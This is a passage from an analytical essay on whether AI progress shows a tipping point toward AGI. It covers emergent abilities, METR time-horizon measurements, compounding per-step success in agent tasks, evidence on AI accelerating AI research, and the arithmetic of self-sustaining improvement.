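Voss still thinks language models are extremely unlikely to grow into AGI with minor enhancements, as he and Mlađan Jovanović argued in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). They objected that the models' knowledge is fixed in advance, that networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and that a system built on correlations fundamentally lacks robust reasoning. Their list of twelve essentials, which includes planning, reasoning about other minds and control over one's own thinking, is much longer than Voss's list from 2002. They also criticised existing cognitive architectures as far too modular and inefficient.

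The objection about reasoning no longer holds, since systems that start from next-token prediction now prove famous conjectures and work out the rules of games they have never seen. The objection about learning has held up much better, because engineers have worked around the fixed parameters without removing the limitation. Voss and Jovanović did think language models could supply general knowledge to a future AGI.

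Goertzel reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 paper, *Generative AI vs. AGI*. He traced many weaknesses of the models of that time to their lack of a proper cognitive architecture. He thought the models might become important parts of a larger system, but that improving them step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing. The agents of 2026 partly support his view, because they combine a model with separate memory and tools. But these additions are far simpler than Webmind or Novamente, and the model does most of the thinking.

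*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, which requires a system's words to connect to something besides other words. Bakshi argues that none of the constraints reduces to another, and concludes that neither more scale nor any single advance in architecture can satisfy them all.

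Two abilities can be different and still have a common cause, so showing that the functions are distinct doesn't show that each had to be built separately. Next-token training taught models both grammar and geography, though grammar doesn't reduce to geography. Bakshi accepts a constraint only if lacking it would stop a system from learning some substantial class of tasks, and that can be tested. An agent that moves a piece in an unfamiliar game, sees the result and corrects its theory either has enough grounding for that task or doesn't need it. Bakshi can fairly reply that benchmarks cover only part of the list, and that few test whether an agent could take on legal obligations or compete in a market for years.

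Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, claims that neural networks can't reach AGI at any scale because they are static and can't restructure themselves. A network's parameters are fixed during use, but the system as a whole can change. A fixed network that reads and writes files has the same general arrangement as Turing's universal computer, so its fixed parameters are no obstacle in principle. Bui also says that networks lack genuine understanding. That claim is closer to the dispute over consciousness than to a question that a test of ability could settle.

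No leading company has relied on scale alone. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer context, image and sound input, tools and a way to carry reasoning forward. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott sorted the remaining gaps by how much invention they would take. They expected ordinary engineering to solve the problems with vision, hearing, speed and made-up answers. They thought only continual learning would need a breakthrough, about as big as the first reasoning models and smaller than the transformer. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

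## Did machine ability arrive at a tipping point?

GPT-5's total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities was about twice GPT-4's, but we can't tell from two totals whether ability rose steadily or jumped. If the tipping-point argument is right, ability should jump at some point. Researchers first reported something like a jump in 2022, but in skills much narrower than general intelligence.

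### Skills that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results from several families of models and plotted the score on each task against the amount of computing used in training. Each model saw a few worked examples and then answered a new question. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the curve for the small models could not have predicted it. In a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion version did far better. In Google's LaMDA family the rise came at 68 billion. So even if arithmetic has a critical size, that size differed about fivefold between two fairly similar families.

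Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. The arithmetic test counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability about p⁵. As p rises smoothly, p⁵ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

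"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring method. First, it rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Second, it found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Third, it produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by using a harsh enough score.

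This argument is convincing about prediction, since someone who tracked the smoother measure would have expected the improvement. It is less convincing about usefulness, because the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A bank, for example, can't use a balance with only four of its five digits right.

The choice of scoring method does not explain every apparent tipping point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and compared their exam results with their loss, the measure of how badly they predict text. Accuracy on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. The same pattern appeared with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

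*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds an explanation that neither side had considered much. The researchers trained the same kind of small network repeatedly from different random starting points and tested each one on adding numbers longer than those it had trained on. The runs fell into two clusters, good and bad, even on a continuous measure. If a larger network is only more likely to land in the good cluster, average ability rises smoothly with size, but a company that trains one very large model sees a single run, which looks like either a breakthrough or a failure.

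*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. The remaining jumps are still weak evidence for a critical mass of functions. Each involves a single skill, and different skills appear at different scales, so a few hundred small jumps could add up to a fairly steady rise in general ability.

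### Fifty steps in a row

The arithmetic of digits also applies to long jobs. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. With 90% success per step, it finishes the job with probability

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

If each step of a 50-step job succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. As with the ten functions that all have to work, a smooth improvement in the parts looks sudden in the finished job, even if no missing function is added.

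Checking can produce the same leap without any improvement in the steps. If the agent notices a share d of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those, with the same chance p of success, then

success per step = p + (1 − p) × d × p.

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps, notices every mistake and retries once gets 99% of steps right and finishes 61% of its jobs. If it notices only half its mistakes, it finishes about 6%. Self-monitoring therefore looks very valuable, but the benefit shrinks if the second try tends to fail for the same reason as the first.

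The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose half the jobs suit the agent and it succeeds at 99.9% of their steps, but it succeeds at only 80.1% of the steps in the other half. The average is still 90% per step, but the agent now finishes about 48% of all jobs instead of 0.5%.

Real agents seem to be closer to this second picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of the company's own research, estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If failure were equally likely at every step, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21%. The longer tasks may also have been of a different kind. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found something similar with GPT-5. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI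 Models*, on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known record of progress on long tasks is METR's "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR works it out as follows:

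1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the curve falls.
4. The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which this chance is one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

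In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, so the figures agree only roughly. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, which METR needed because the old one was nearly too easy for the models. METR (2026) acknowledged that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set took people eight hours or more, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed to one estimate with an error range of 5 to 66 hours.

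Most of the established tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that such tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. For example, few carry a penalty for mistakes, and none involves other agents. He also thought the sample of people was too small and too close to METR's own circle.

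METR has since added tasks that need judgement, and models did badly at some of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap is even wider when benchmarks are compared with everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's times come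 from people new to a task, and an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. But Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark estimates did, which is harder to explain by people's familiarity with the project.

### Why fast growth isn't a threshold

A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, but its curve has no special point. It takes as long to grow from one minute to two as from ten hours to 20.

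Where the tipping point appears to be usually depends on what the user needs. A company that needs eight-hour tasks done has no use for an agent with a two-hour horizon. At this pace, little more than seven months later it has an agent that succeeds at eight-hour tasks half the time, and it could reasonably call the change sudden. A company that needs only half-hour tasks done would have noticed a sudden change earlier on the same curve.

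If AI had passed a threshold, the doubling time should have changed, and it has. Kwa, West and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019, roughly twice the recent figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined in April 2026. It warned that these three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because companies can check answers automatically. A productive new training method explains that pattern better than a complete set of functions would, since a machine that had just acquired its last missing function should also improve at open-ended work.

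Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best candidate for a jump between one model and the next. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos's general test scores into time horizons and found 2.86 doublings in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. The 87-hour figure now looks too high, because METR's top result for public models in November was 27 hours, though on different tasks. The jump may also partly reflect release dates. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos, but that the record looks like a general acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

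Another measure gives a different history again. In November OpenAI published the loss of its models after their initial training on text. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet models got much better at mathematics and programming during those flat years, mostly through later training. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.)

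Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one point always means the same improvement, in the way that a degree Celsius is about the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer. Without such a scale, whether a gain looks like a leap or a small step depends partly on the test. I think this is right, and it makes a tipping point in general ability very hard to establish from scores alone.

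### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Self-sustaining improvement is a separate question, because an AI could speed up its own development without any sudden jump in a test score. Google DeepMind's two main statements appear to contradict each other.

In October 2026, Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

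At the end of November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* explains that he meant AI systems helping to develop future ones, with people still overseeing the work. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also said much of the improvement came from bets made six or seven months earlier and that there had been no big sudden change.

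Both statements could be true. If new ideas get harder to find as a field matures, AI help might be keeping progress steady. The later statement also covered newer models. Still, the October report is the better evidence because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu gave an interviewer his judgement without figures.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's researchers worked there for 11 weeks and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed around 80% of the current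 acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though that number is very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the faster pace.

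Measures of individual work are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's effective output, though some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

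OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, one of them said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

METR has also compared AI and human researchers by cost, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on an already highly optimised version. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the best was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. Newer models might do better, but claims of self-improvement should be tested with comparisons like this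 one, which count the cost of the AI and its experiments as well as the result.

### Does one improvement lead to more than one other?

In Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile, the process sustains itself only if k, the average number of further ideas that each idea prompts, is above 1. The pace of research can double even when k is below 1. Suppose there would be one improvement a month without AI help, and there are two with it. If each chain of improvements has ended, then 1 / (1 − k) = 2, so k is 0.5. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration gives values of k from about 0.23 to 0.67, even if we credit all of it to AI.

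This estimate is crude and could be much too low. AI help on this scale is recent, so the chains may still be getting longer. A process with k above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated, so one measurement of speed can't show whether k is above 1.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into stages. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable AI. He asks whether the loop would accelerate if computing power were held fixed.

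With invented numbers, suppose 1% more capability gives 3% more labour, 1% more labour gives 0.3% more effective effort because experiments have to wait for chips, and 1% more effort gives 0.8% more capability. Then one turn of the loop gives

3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72,

so each 1% gain leads to a further 0.72%, and progress gradually slows unless somebody adds more chips or people. If better planning of experiments raised the middle number to 0.5, the product would be 1.2 and progress would speed up. A modest change in one stage can therefore decide the result.

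Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for runaway growth afterwards. A doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later. METR also saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident.

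A company could measure k more directly with an experiment:

1. Choose a unit of improvement, such as a 10% cut in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on hidden tasks.
2. Divide similar research teams at random. Give half of them the new model and the other half the old one, with the same staff, chips and total budget, including the cost of running the AI.
3. Count the units each half discovers before the next model replaces the new one.
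4. Divide the difference by the number of units that separate the new model from the old.

Suppose the new model is five units better than the old one, and the teams using it find 12 further units of improvement while the teams without it find eight. The difference is four units, so k is 4/5, or 0.8. If the teams using it find 14, k is 6/5, or 1.2. The company would have to repeat the experiment over several generations, since k can fall as the easier discoveries run out, and test the gains on open-ended work too. No company has published such an experiment. It would slow the company's research, because half the researchers would have to work for months without the best tool.

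### How fast organisations can change

Even a sudden gain in ability needn't have sudden effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement.

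Their claim rests on simple arithmetic. If AI does 70% of a job ten times faster and the remaining 30% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37 of the original time, so it is only 2.7 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise this to 3.3. The remaining 30% might be a safety review, a negotiation with a supplier, or a manager deciding what the company wants, and shortening it means reorganising the work.

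This argument is more persuasive for a hospital than for an AI laboratory, which can change its procedures quickly and has strong reasons to. When OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. In a laboratory like that, the slow 30% might shrink fairly soon. Elsewhere, the effects could still arrive over many years and at different times in different industries. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shane Legg and 14 co-authors, similarly describes a series of social changes as more likely than a single leap when AI reaches human level, according to Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026).
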